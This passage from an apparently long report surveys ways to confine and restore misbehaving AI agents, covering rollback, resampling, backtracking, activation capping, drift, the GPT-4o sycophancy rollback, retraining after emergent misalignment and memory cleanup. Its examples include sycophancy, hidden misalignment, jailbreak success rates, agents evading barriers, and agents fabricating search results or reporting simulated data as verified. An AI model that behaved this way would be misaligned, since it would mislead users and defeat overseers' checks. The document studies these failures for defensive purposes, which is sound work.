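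Rollback can also erase work that other people did after the agent acted. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests of undo methods, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

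Databases have the same problem. When the researchers undid the creation of a table after somebody had added a row to it, the database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the row was lost. If the billing company restores last night's customer table, it may lose the records of everyone who signed up this morning. An undo procedure should therefore check for later changes before it replaces anything.

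It is less clear that the levels improve decisions about when to ask for approval. The researchers applied an approval rule based on the levels to 2,158 recorded agent runs. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval before any write. But it would have caught the 11 extra cases only because it treats web access as a way for data to leak. On harmless runs, the two rules would have required approval almost equally often.

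A fixed list also can't cover every situation. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores each proposed action's reversibility, taking into account its cost and side effects. This could help with unfamiliar combinations of actions, but the score depends on how accurately the system describes the agent's surroundings.

### Choosing a good way to clean up

Many failures have no single correct repair. If an agent installs a malicious update, it could disconnect the computer, remove the update or wipe the disk and start again. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines harm recovery as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer, and assumes that a detector has already found the harm.

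To learn what people prefer, the researchers used a language model to write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. They first asked 20 people to compare plans and explain their choices. From these answers they identified eight qualities, such as speed, focus and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans on these qualities and chose the plan they would want, giving 1,130 judgments.

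People preferred plans they rated as fast and closely focused on the main problem. With the other ratings held equal, they were less likely to choose a more comprehensive plan. The other five qualities, including the likelihood of success, had no clear effect overall. Preferences also varied with the situation. For example, communication and respect for the user's choices mattered more in mental health support, and speed mattered more in traffic routing.

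When two people judged the same pair of plans, they often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values, though some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of rating long plans for imaginary events. Either way, treating the average preference as a standard for every recovery would be risky. For example, a quick, focused repair of the billing system might restore the deleted customers without checking whether the service had skipped their invoices.

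The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a Linux desktop. Each task starts after an agent has caused harm, and the agent has at most 15 or 50 actions to respond. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. A good response is to delete the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right channel and tell the people concerned. But the agent can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the data.

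They compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One responded directly, while the other two each drafted ten plans and used a second model to choose among them. When the second model was a small one trained on the 1,130 judgments, the agent scored 120 rating points above the direct version, so people would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. When the second model was GPT-4.1 with a written description of the eight qualities, the gain was 75 points, or about 61%. The advantage was clearest with the 15-action limit.

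The researchers didn't test an agent that drafted ten plans and picked one at random, so some of this gain may come simply from planning before acting. The ratings also show only which of two recoveries people preferred, not how much of the harm either one repaired.

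## Can resampling or steering bring a model's behaviour back within bounds?

A bad output is much easier to deal with before it leaves the harness. The harness can resample the output, or it can steer the model back towards what the operator intended while the model is still working. Steering can be as simple as adding a reminder to the conversation, or it can involve changing the numbers inside the network. Neither method repairs anything the agent has already done.

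### What another draw can fix

Suppose that, for a given prompt, a share r of the model's draws is bad. A detector rejects a share d of the bad draws and a share f of the good ones, and the harness redraws until a draw passes. On each draw, the chance of a bad output that passes is r(1 − d), and the chance of a good output that passes is (1 − r)(1 − f). The bad share of the outputs that the harness releases is therefore

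r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

If 5% of draws are bad, and the detector rejects 90% of bad draws and 2% of good ones, only about 0.5% of released outputs are bad. But on a hard prompt, such as a clever jailbreak, 90% of draws might be bad. With the same detector, about 48% of released outputs would then be bad.

Every draw has the same odds, so the number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. Allowing a thousand draws instead of ten doesn't help with bad outputs that the detector misses.

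The formula also assumes that the detector misses bad outputs at random, but real detectors tend to miss particular kinds. Suppose that 80% of draws on the hard prompt are blatantly harmful, 10% are subtly harmful and 10% are good. If the detector always rejects the blatantly harmful outputs and never rejects the subtly harmful ones, about half of the released outputs will be subtly harmful, up from 10% of draws.

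Choosing the draw with the best detector score can further favour harmful outputs that the detector misses. If 1% of draws contain a kind of harm that earns the highest score, the draw chosen from 20 has an 18% chance of containing it, and the draw chosen from 100 has a 63% chance.

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested resampling with a poor detector. The researchers drew 500 responses to each prompt from LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, and had the same model choose the best one. The 7-billion-parameter version was only 52% accurate at judging whether a response was harmful, barely better than chance, and its share of harmless responses was 64.4% with either one draw or 500. The 30-billion-parameter version was 81% accurate, and its harmless share rose from 82.2% to 88.1%.

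### When to stop redrawing

A harness can't resample forever, so it usually caps retries and refuses the request when it reaches the cap. The table continues the example above with the same detector.

| Draws allowed before refusal | Ordinary prompt: bad output released | Ordinary prompt: refused | Hard prompt: bad output released | Hard prompt: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 9% | 81% |
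| 2 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 16% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 31% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 47% | 2% |

One retry removes nearly all the unnecessary refusals on the ordinary prompt and adds almost no risk, but on the hard prompt each retry is another chance for a bad output to get past the detector.

Whether a prompt is ordinary or hard isn't known in advance, but rejected draws are good evidence that it is hard. Three rejections in a row would happen about 0.03% of the time on the ordinary prompt and 54% of the time on the hard one. A cap of two or three draws therefore seems sensible when a bad output could do serious harm.

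Refusal is a good fallback for a chatbot that only produces text, but it can leave an agent's work half done, as a shutdown can.

### Rewinding within a response

Redrawing a whole response also discards its good parts. RAIN, proposed by Li and colleagues, instead rewinds while the model is writing. The model tries several short continuations, scores each for harm, and goes back to try others, spending more time on those that scored well. It then commits to one and moves on. RAIN raised the share of harmless responses from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA to 97%, compared with 88.1% for drawing 500 full responses. RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation.

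Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained the model itself to produce a special reset token when its response becomes unsafe. The software that delivers the response deletes everything before that token, and the model writes a new response. The deleted text stays in the model's context, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

With this training, the share of unsafe responses to a set of harmful prompts fell from about 5% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B, a later Meta model. The model reset on about half of these prompts, sometimes even though its first attempt was safe. Resets delayed the response by about a second on average. The model almost never reset on ordinary prompts.

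A user can resample too, by repeating a question until the model gives a harmful answer. When Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt, the ordinary version of Llama produced at least one unsafe response for 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the version with resets. A cap on the harness's own retries doesn't prevent this, so an operator may also need to limit repeated requests from the same user.

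Resets were also fairly resistant to attackers who knew about them. An attack designed to suppress the reset token succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 73% against the ordinary model. But an older method that writes long, natural-sounding jailbreaks succeeded 37% of the time, perhaps because its prompts looked unlike anything in the training data.

A full reset is wasteful when one offensive sentence appears after several pages of good text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any point in its response and replace only the harmful part. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) simplify this in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, where the model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, then continues writing.

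They first show the model examples of good text with a harmful passage inserted, then train it on its own mistakes. A critic, which is another language model, reads each finished response and assigns a reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe response without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
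| Deleted text that was safe | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |

On a set of harmful queries, the trained models gave harmful responses 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 14% to 17% for models that had seen only the examples and 24% to 28% for ordinary models. Most of the reduction came from deletion during use. Preventing one trained model from deleting raised its harmful response rate from 1% to 18%. A critic that was 82% accurate, instead of about 98%, still produced models with harmful response rates of 2% to 4%.

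Under these rewards, a response with a corrected violation scores the same as one that never contained a violation. That is reasonable only if nobody sees the violation before it is corrected. Many products display text as the model writes it, so the software has to hold back the most recent tokens in a buffer. If the buffer holds 50 tokens and the model deletes 80, the user has already seen 30 of them, and those 30 are outside the recovery boundary, just like a sent email.

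*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. During training, a guard model checks the working and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The researchers save everything up to that point, later have the model continue from it, and reward it for reaching a safe answer. The model learns to change course without deleting anything. Zhang and colleagues argue that recovery examples written by another model cover too few of the model's own mistakes, and that these mistakes change as training goes on.

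Rewinding can also work without retraining the main model. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a common method for speeding up generation, in which a small model drafts each segment of text and a large one checks it. A small added classifier scores each segment for safety. If the score is too low, the system deletes the segment and inserts a reflection prompt, which tells the model to check for harm and refuse if it finds any. The small model then drafts 20 new segments, and the system keeps the one with the highest safety score. The system limits the number of retries for each segment.

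The researchers removed parts of the system in turn and tested each version on seven kinds of jailbreak and a set of harmless questions. These are the results with Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the large model:

| Version | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| Refuse at the first alarm | 1% | 73% |
| 20 new drafts without the reflection prompt | 44% | 6% |
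| Reflection prompt with one new draft | 27% | 8% |
| Full system | 7% | 10% |

Refusing at the first alarm stopped almost every attack but made the model nearly useless for these questions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's high false alarm rate. Checking every segment makes the problem worse. If errors were independent, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 2% per segment would wrongly stop about 64% of harmless 50-segment responses.

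The 20 new drafts helped much less without the reflection prompt, which is consistent with the formula. The reflection prompt lowers r, the share of bad drafts, while drawing more drafts from the same context does not. The system also picks the highest-scoring draft even if all 20 are poor, so a cautious operator would have it refuse when none reaches the threshold.

For tool calls, exact rules can sometimes replace the classifier. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks a call while the model is still writing it. If the call breaks a rule, the system goes back only to the last part that satisfies the rules. If the billing agent names the right customer but too large a refund, a system like this could discard the amount and keep the rest. An attacker then has no classifier to mislead, but the protection depends on how good the rules are.

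### Drift over a conversation

A model's behaviour can drift out of bounds over many turns, with no single response bad enough to trigger a detector. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured this drift by comparing each tested model's next-token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn. Their measure, D, is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they diverge.

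The researchers propose that D changes from one turn to the next as follows:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − δ

Here g is the systematic change from turn to turn, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. In the simplest version, g(D) = a + b·D. If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b, where the push away from the reference and the pull back towards it cancel.

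Suppose a is 6 and b is −0.5. Ignoring noise, if D starts at 0, it moves to 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25, and settles at 12. If a reminder at every turn reduces D by 2, D settles at 8 instead. The effect of a single reminder wears off. If one reminder lowers D from 12 to 8, the next values are 10, 11 and 11.5, so an operator who relies on reminders has to keep repeating them.

Dongre and colleagues measured divergence in two settings. In one, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic style while it was given new instructions to be more conversational. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a set of simulated shopping and airline conversations. Divergence levelled off in both settings.

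In τ-bench, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A separate model rated how well the responses fitted the customer's goal. With reminders, the average rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5, which is a clear improvement but still well below the maximum.

The evidence for a pull back towards the reference is weaker. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the fitted *b* was about −1 both with and without reminders. When *b* is exactly −1, the current divergence drops out of the equation and the next value is the constant *a* plus noise. That fits a steady gap between two models better than drift that builds up and then recedes. The fitted level for this model also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

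With reminders, the level for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but b was −2.4. When b is below −2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the equation doesn't predict a stable level. These fits are probably too rough to guide an operator in choosing how often to send reminders.

Drift also levels off in longer and more realistic sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with more than a thousand user turns. They copied the context at several points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, and then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length.

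One study scored 23 models from 0 to 3 on how closely they kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant in a long session. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop was often present at the first measurement and persisted without steadily growing. Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reliably reverse the drop.

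Inserting a short exchange into the conversation restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. The exchange reminded the model of its role and showed the expected style of answer. However, control tests with other inserted text suggest that part of the effect may come from the interruption itself.

### Activation capping

Reminders work only if the model follows them. An operator with access to the network's internals can instead change its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, developed one such method, activation capping, in *The Assistant Axis*.

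They first asked three open models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis. The higher the model's position along this axis, the more it is behaving like its usual assistant self rather than playing someone else.

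Activation capping sets a floor on this position. At each chosen layer of the network, it replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position and τ is the floor. If the floor is 10 and the position is 12, nothing changes. If the position is 7, the formula adds 3 units along the axis and brings it up to 10. Like a barrier function, capping both confines and restores. It needs no saved checkpoint, because the floor itself defines where to return.

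Lu and colleagues tried several floors and ranges of layers. They got the best results with a floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. That floor is close to the average position for normal assistant responses, so the method probably makes small changes to many ordinary responses as well as large changes to unusual ones.

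With these settings, harmful responses to jailbreaks that give the model a new character fell by nearly 60%. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping works. Without capping, such jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

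Capping also changed the models' responses in conversations that had gone wrong without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and said they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged them. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

Therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved all three models well away from their usual position, while coding and writing conversations moved them only slightly. The user's latest message predicted the model's position fairly well but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous response. This is consistent with the fitted value of b near −1 in the other study. It also helps explain why a few practical questions brought Qwen back towards its usual behaviour after a jailbreak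 about insider trading.

But the axis measures a model's character rather than the harm it does. Lu and colleagues found that angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. When the billing agent deletes the customer records, it is making a mistake in an ordinary coding job, so it is likely to be near its normal position on the axis and a cap wouldn't stop it.

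The right floor also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. When they used the English axis and floor, the model's normal state was above the floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would push even normal behaviour towards the English assistant, most strongly in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues didn't test how this would affect the quality of the answers.

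Simple steering, which adds a fixed amount along the axis at every token, transferred better. In nine languages, it reduced harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made only a small difference.

Lu and colleagues didn't test frontier models or reasoning models. Capping also requires access to the network's internals, so a company that uses a closed model through its developer's service can't add it without the developer's help.

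### Is a stable level of drift a safe one?

A model can settle into harmful behaviour. In another conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, a user came to believe that they were awakening a conscious AI. Qwen moved far from its usual position and stayed there, encouraging the belief even after the user mentioned that their family was worried.

Stable drift can also be harmless. In many of the changes in the coding sessions, a model named a favourite programming language when it would normally have said it had none. When the drifted models continued the same coding task, their tool calls were more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful context rather than to the drift. In chats without tools, the same histories led the models to break formatting rules and write longer answers, which could matter if another program has to read the output.

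Dongre and colleagues measure a model's distance from GPT-4.1, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in unusual words may score worse than one that makes the same mistake as GPT-4.1.

Even if D did measure danger, a safe average wouldn't make every turn safe. In the earlier example, reminders lowered the stable level of D from 12 to 8. Suppose behaviour is dangerous when D exceeds 14, and D is normally distributed around its stable level with a standard deviation of 3. The reminders would then cut the share of dangerous turns from about 25% to 2%. But over 100 turns, the chance of at least one dangerous turn would still be about 90%, assuming the turns are independent.

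If a chatbot produces a dangerous turn, the next reminder may correct it before it does much harm. But an agent that can delete records or send money may do serious harm in one such turn, so those actions still need a permission limit, however stable the model's average behaviour is.

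## How are a model's weights and an agent's memory restored?

Reminders and activation caps do not change a model's weights. If training has put a fault in the weights, it can reappear in any new conversation, and the developer must either restore earlier weights or train the fault out. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next can also carry a fault in its memory.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

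In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model for good responses in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

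The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on what users liked. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

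The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to reverse the update.

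The rollback restored the old behaviour but couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice. It also left the training and tests unchanged, so another sycophantic model could have been released. OpenAI therefore added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch.

This was close to the best case for a version rollback because the fault was recent, OpenAI controlled the service, and the previous version had already been widely used.

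### When an earlier version isn't enough

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of action a developer can take when a released model proves dangerous: block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. Most of these confine the model rather than restore it, which can give the developer time to repair it.

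A shutdown may have to include earlier versions if the developer can't tell whether they share the problem. The danger may also come from something other than a change in the weights. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on users' prompts. This makes autonomous agents practical, and attackers use them to destabilise a small country's government. An older model might be just as useful to the attackers, so the company restores the old limit, with exceptions for approved customers such as emergency services.

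Withdrawal also becomes harder as more products depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with their customers in advance.

All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies or make anyone stop using them. A company that runs a downloaded model can still roll back its own system if it learns of the fault and has kept an earlier version.

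### Training a fault out

Developers can also repair a model with further training. Much of the evidence for this comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other areas. For example, after training on code with hidden security flaws, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a little good data could reverse this misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then continued training on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5%.

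However, some behaviours in a broader set of tests didn't fully return to their original levels. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health data seems to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour but left more of the original fault in place.

Later work supports the finding that repair is often easy. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) tested repairs on three open models, pairing different sources of bad and good data. Misalignment was low after most repairs, whether or not the good data resembled the bad.

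But a repaired model may still misbehave in contexts that ordinary tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. With the largest amount, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the bad training data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. The repair had therefore removed most of the fault, but the original model's rate was zero.

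The same researchers found a much larger gap when they mixed good and bad examples in one round of training. With insecure code as 20% of the data, GPT-4o looked well aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the code format. Tests of a repair should therefore include prompts that resemble the suspected bad data.

The speed of a repair may also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data while keeping its meaning, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Therefore, 120 examples may not be enough elsewhere.

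Repeated repairs may also make a model less useful. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), models' usefulness declined modestly over five rounds of harmful training and repair. Even when both steps used the same dataset with the preferred answers swapped, the repair didn't return the model to its original state. Training on one widely used safety dataset lowered Llama 3.1's unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. In later rounds the score settled at about 0.77, and neither harmful training nor repair changed it much.

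### Restoring saved weights compared with repairing them

Suppose the billing company trains its own copy of the agent's model each week on code changes its engineers have approved. Some insecure code enters the training data in week 4, and in week 8 the agent starts giving strange advice. Restoring the weights from week 3 would remove the fault, but also everything the model had learned about the company's code since then. Repairing the current weights could keep most of that knowledge, but the company would need to know what to correct.

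| | Restore saved weights | Repair by further training |
|---|---|---|
| Later learning | Lost | Mostly kept |
| What the developer must know | When the fault began | What the fault is and where it appears |
| What the developer needs | A copy from before the fault | Good training data and tests that reveal the fault |
| Likely failure | The saved copy already has the fault | The fault survives in untested contexts |

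A fault may begin well before the first failed test. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, that was more active in misaligned models. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero on misalignment tests. Misaligned answers appeared only with at least 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. If the billing company's tests first failed in week 6, the weights from week 5 might already contain the fault despite passing every test. Checking internal features could help the company choose an older copy, although so far this has worked mainly for a fault that researchers already knew about.

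Restoring an earlier version of a model may sacrifice less task performance if the developer saves copies during training, not just at the end. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learn their intended task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping earlier avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models in the study developed emergent misalignment consistently, so the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from a few large models.

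### Removing a bad memory

Some agents change themselves without changing their weights, by saving notes for later jobs, editing their own prompts or writing skills, which are reusable procedures that often include code. Restoring such an agent's workspace doesn't remove a bad lesson that the harness has stored outside it.

Suppose the billing agent saves a note that customers with the same name and postcode are duplicates. Over the next month, the harness condenses the agent's notes into a summary, the agent writes a skill for merging duplicates, and another agent copies the skill. If an engineer then deletes the note, the summary and both copies of the skill still contain the mistake.

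*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey from October 2026, argues that a rollback must extend to everything derived from a bad record. This can include search indices, workflow rules, permissions, saved plans and files shared with other agents. The engineer has to find all of these, because an attacker can use any that remain to influence the agent again.

The survey recommends quarantining the record before deleting it. The harness stops using the record but keeps it, so the engineer can still trace what came from it. After correcting or removing each derived item, the engineer recreates the situation that caused the failure and checks whether the agent fails again. The engineer should also list any copies they couldn't reach, because a successful test doesn't show that those copies are harmless.

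Operators can also mistake a fault in the memory for one in the model. The survey describes a study in which poisoned shared memory made a model appear misaligned. Retraining would have been expensive and would have left the bad records in place. Running the same model with an empty memory is a sensible first check.

Researchers have studied removing memories much less than using them. Of the 435 works in *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 cover three tasks: correcting stored information, compensating for a half-finished job and undoing an external effect. These are counts of research papers, so they don't show how many products offer rollback.

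Many forgetting methods lower the priority of old records instead of deleting them, so a suitable query can still retrieve the records. Some agents store lessons in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the main model. An engineer can't delete a single fact from an adapter as they could from a database, and removing the whole adapter also discards every useful lesson in it.

Cleaning up memories is difficult, so it makes sense to check them before an agent saves or uses them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes a benchmark in which the system labelled each memory with the actions that memory authorised. Across 350 pairs of test cases, this cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while success on authorised tasks barely changed, at about 40%. The labels would stop a customer's remark from being treated as permission for a refund, but they wouldn't correct a false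 belief about duplicate records.

### Testing an agent's changes to itself

An agent's proposed change to its own prompt, memory or skills could go through a similar check. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a gate that tests each update before the agent keeps it. The agent can't alter the update once testing begins, and the gate uses new test tasks each time so that the agent can't tailor its changes to them.

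The gate also has to allow for errors by the evaluator, which may be another language model that likes the new version's style. On a separate set of tasks, the gate compares the evaluator's scores with those from a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the real improvement:

L = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c)/m)

Here d is the average improvement that the evaluator reports on n tasks, and w is its average overestimate of the improvement on m other tasks. The square roots allow for chance, and e and c are the permitted error rates. If the evaluator reports an improvement of 0.15 but overestimates updates by 0.25, the real effect is about −0.10, so the update is harmful. The gate accepts an update only if L reaches a minimum set in advance.

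Other tests check that the update hasn't damaged abilities the operator wants to protect. They compare it with a fixed reference version rather than the latest one. If each update were compared with the one before and allowed to score 0.02 lower, 20 updates could lower a score by 0.40 without failing a test. The gate also requires the update to satisfy fixed rules, such as permission limits, however well it scores.

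Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation with artificial scores and no real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten proposed updates, and each update had an even chance of being helpful or harmful. The simulation compared the full gate with one that trusted the evaluator. These are the results with 5,000 tasks in each sample:

| How much the evaluator overrated updates | Campaigns where the trusting gate accepted a harmful update | Campaigns where the full gate did | Helpful updates the full gate accepted |
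|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |

The harmful updates had a real effect of −0.10, and the minimum for acceptance was 0.05. When the evaluator overrated them by 0.10, they looked neutral and failed. When it overrated them by 0.25, they looked like improvements of 0.15 and passed. About 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns would contain at least one harmful update by chance, so the trusting gate seems to have stopped almost none of them. With an evaluator this optimistic, the trusting gate was therefore little better than no gate, which would let through every harmful update regardless of the evaluator's accuracy.

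The full gate's protection depends on measuring the evaluator's error on representative tasks. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the sample used to measure its error. The full gate then accepted a harmful update in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

The gate also needs a lot of testing. With 20,000 tasks in each sample it accepted every helpful update, but smaller improvements are harder to confirm. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, the first update needs about 85,000 evaluations for each measure and the hundredth about 232,000, because the gate becomes stricter with each update to limit the chance of ever accepting a bad one. That much testing might be practical for short tasks that a program can mark, but hardly for billing repairs that each take an hour and need a person to judge.

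An update that passes then enters a canary stage, where it handles a small share of the work with limited permissions. If it performs badly, the operator restores the previous version. If the update changed how the agent stores its memory, the previous version may not be able to read the newer records, so the operator needs a saved copy of the old memory or a tested way to convert the records back.

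## Which failures does each kind handle, and how are the two combined?

The table rates confining and restorative mechanisms against eight kinds of failure and gives the reason for each rating.

| Failure | Confining mechanism | Restorative mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| One irreversible act, such as a payment | Strong: a limit can stop the payment before it leaves | Weak: a rollback can't recall the money, and compensation may fail |
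| Slow drift | Partial: limits cap the harm from any one step, but every step may stay within them | Strong if something compares behaviour with a fixed reference, since otherwise nobody knows when to act |
| Honest error inside permitted actions | Weak: the rules allow the action | Strong if someone notices and a checkpoint covers the damage |
| Injected instructions | Strong if permission depends on where the data came from; otherwise limits only cap the damage | Partial: a rollback removes the effects, but the agent may read the instructions again |
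| Corrupted memory | Partial: checks keep out some bad records, and limits cap what the agent does with the rest | Strong if the operator finds a clean copy and everything derived from the bad record |
| Undetected harm | Strong for anything a fixed limit forbids, since the limit doesn't have to recognise harm | None: nothing starts the recovery |
| Deliberate evasion | Strong if the agent can't alter the barrier or find a gap in it | Weak: the agent can hide the harm, and can try again after a rollback |
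| Misled detector | Strong for fixed limits, which have no detector; weak for filters that rely on the misled one | Weak: a miss leaves the harm in place, and a false alarm discards good work |

An attacker can also exploit false alarms, by sending messages that look suspicious enough to keep triggering rollbacks.

Confinement handles honest errors badly, partly because most rules apply to each action separately. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes rules that also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent that has read confidential data might be blocked from sending anything outside the company for the rest of the session. Such rules catch some harmful combinations of harmless steps, but only those somebody has anticipated. Tallam has tested the software that applies the rules, but not yet a full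 system with live agents.

### Where errors enter long runs

How much an operator should invest in each kind depends on which failures are common. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. A language model read the full record of each run and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. It then judged which controls could have detected that error and acted on the part of the system it affected.

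Errors typically entered 18% of the way through a run, long before the visible failure. In 42% of runs, the first error was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. The first error was usually in the agent's own plan or beliefs, not in a file or an outside service.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so they soon got stuck again.

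These are some of the controls that could have reached the errors. More than one could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
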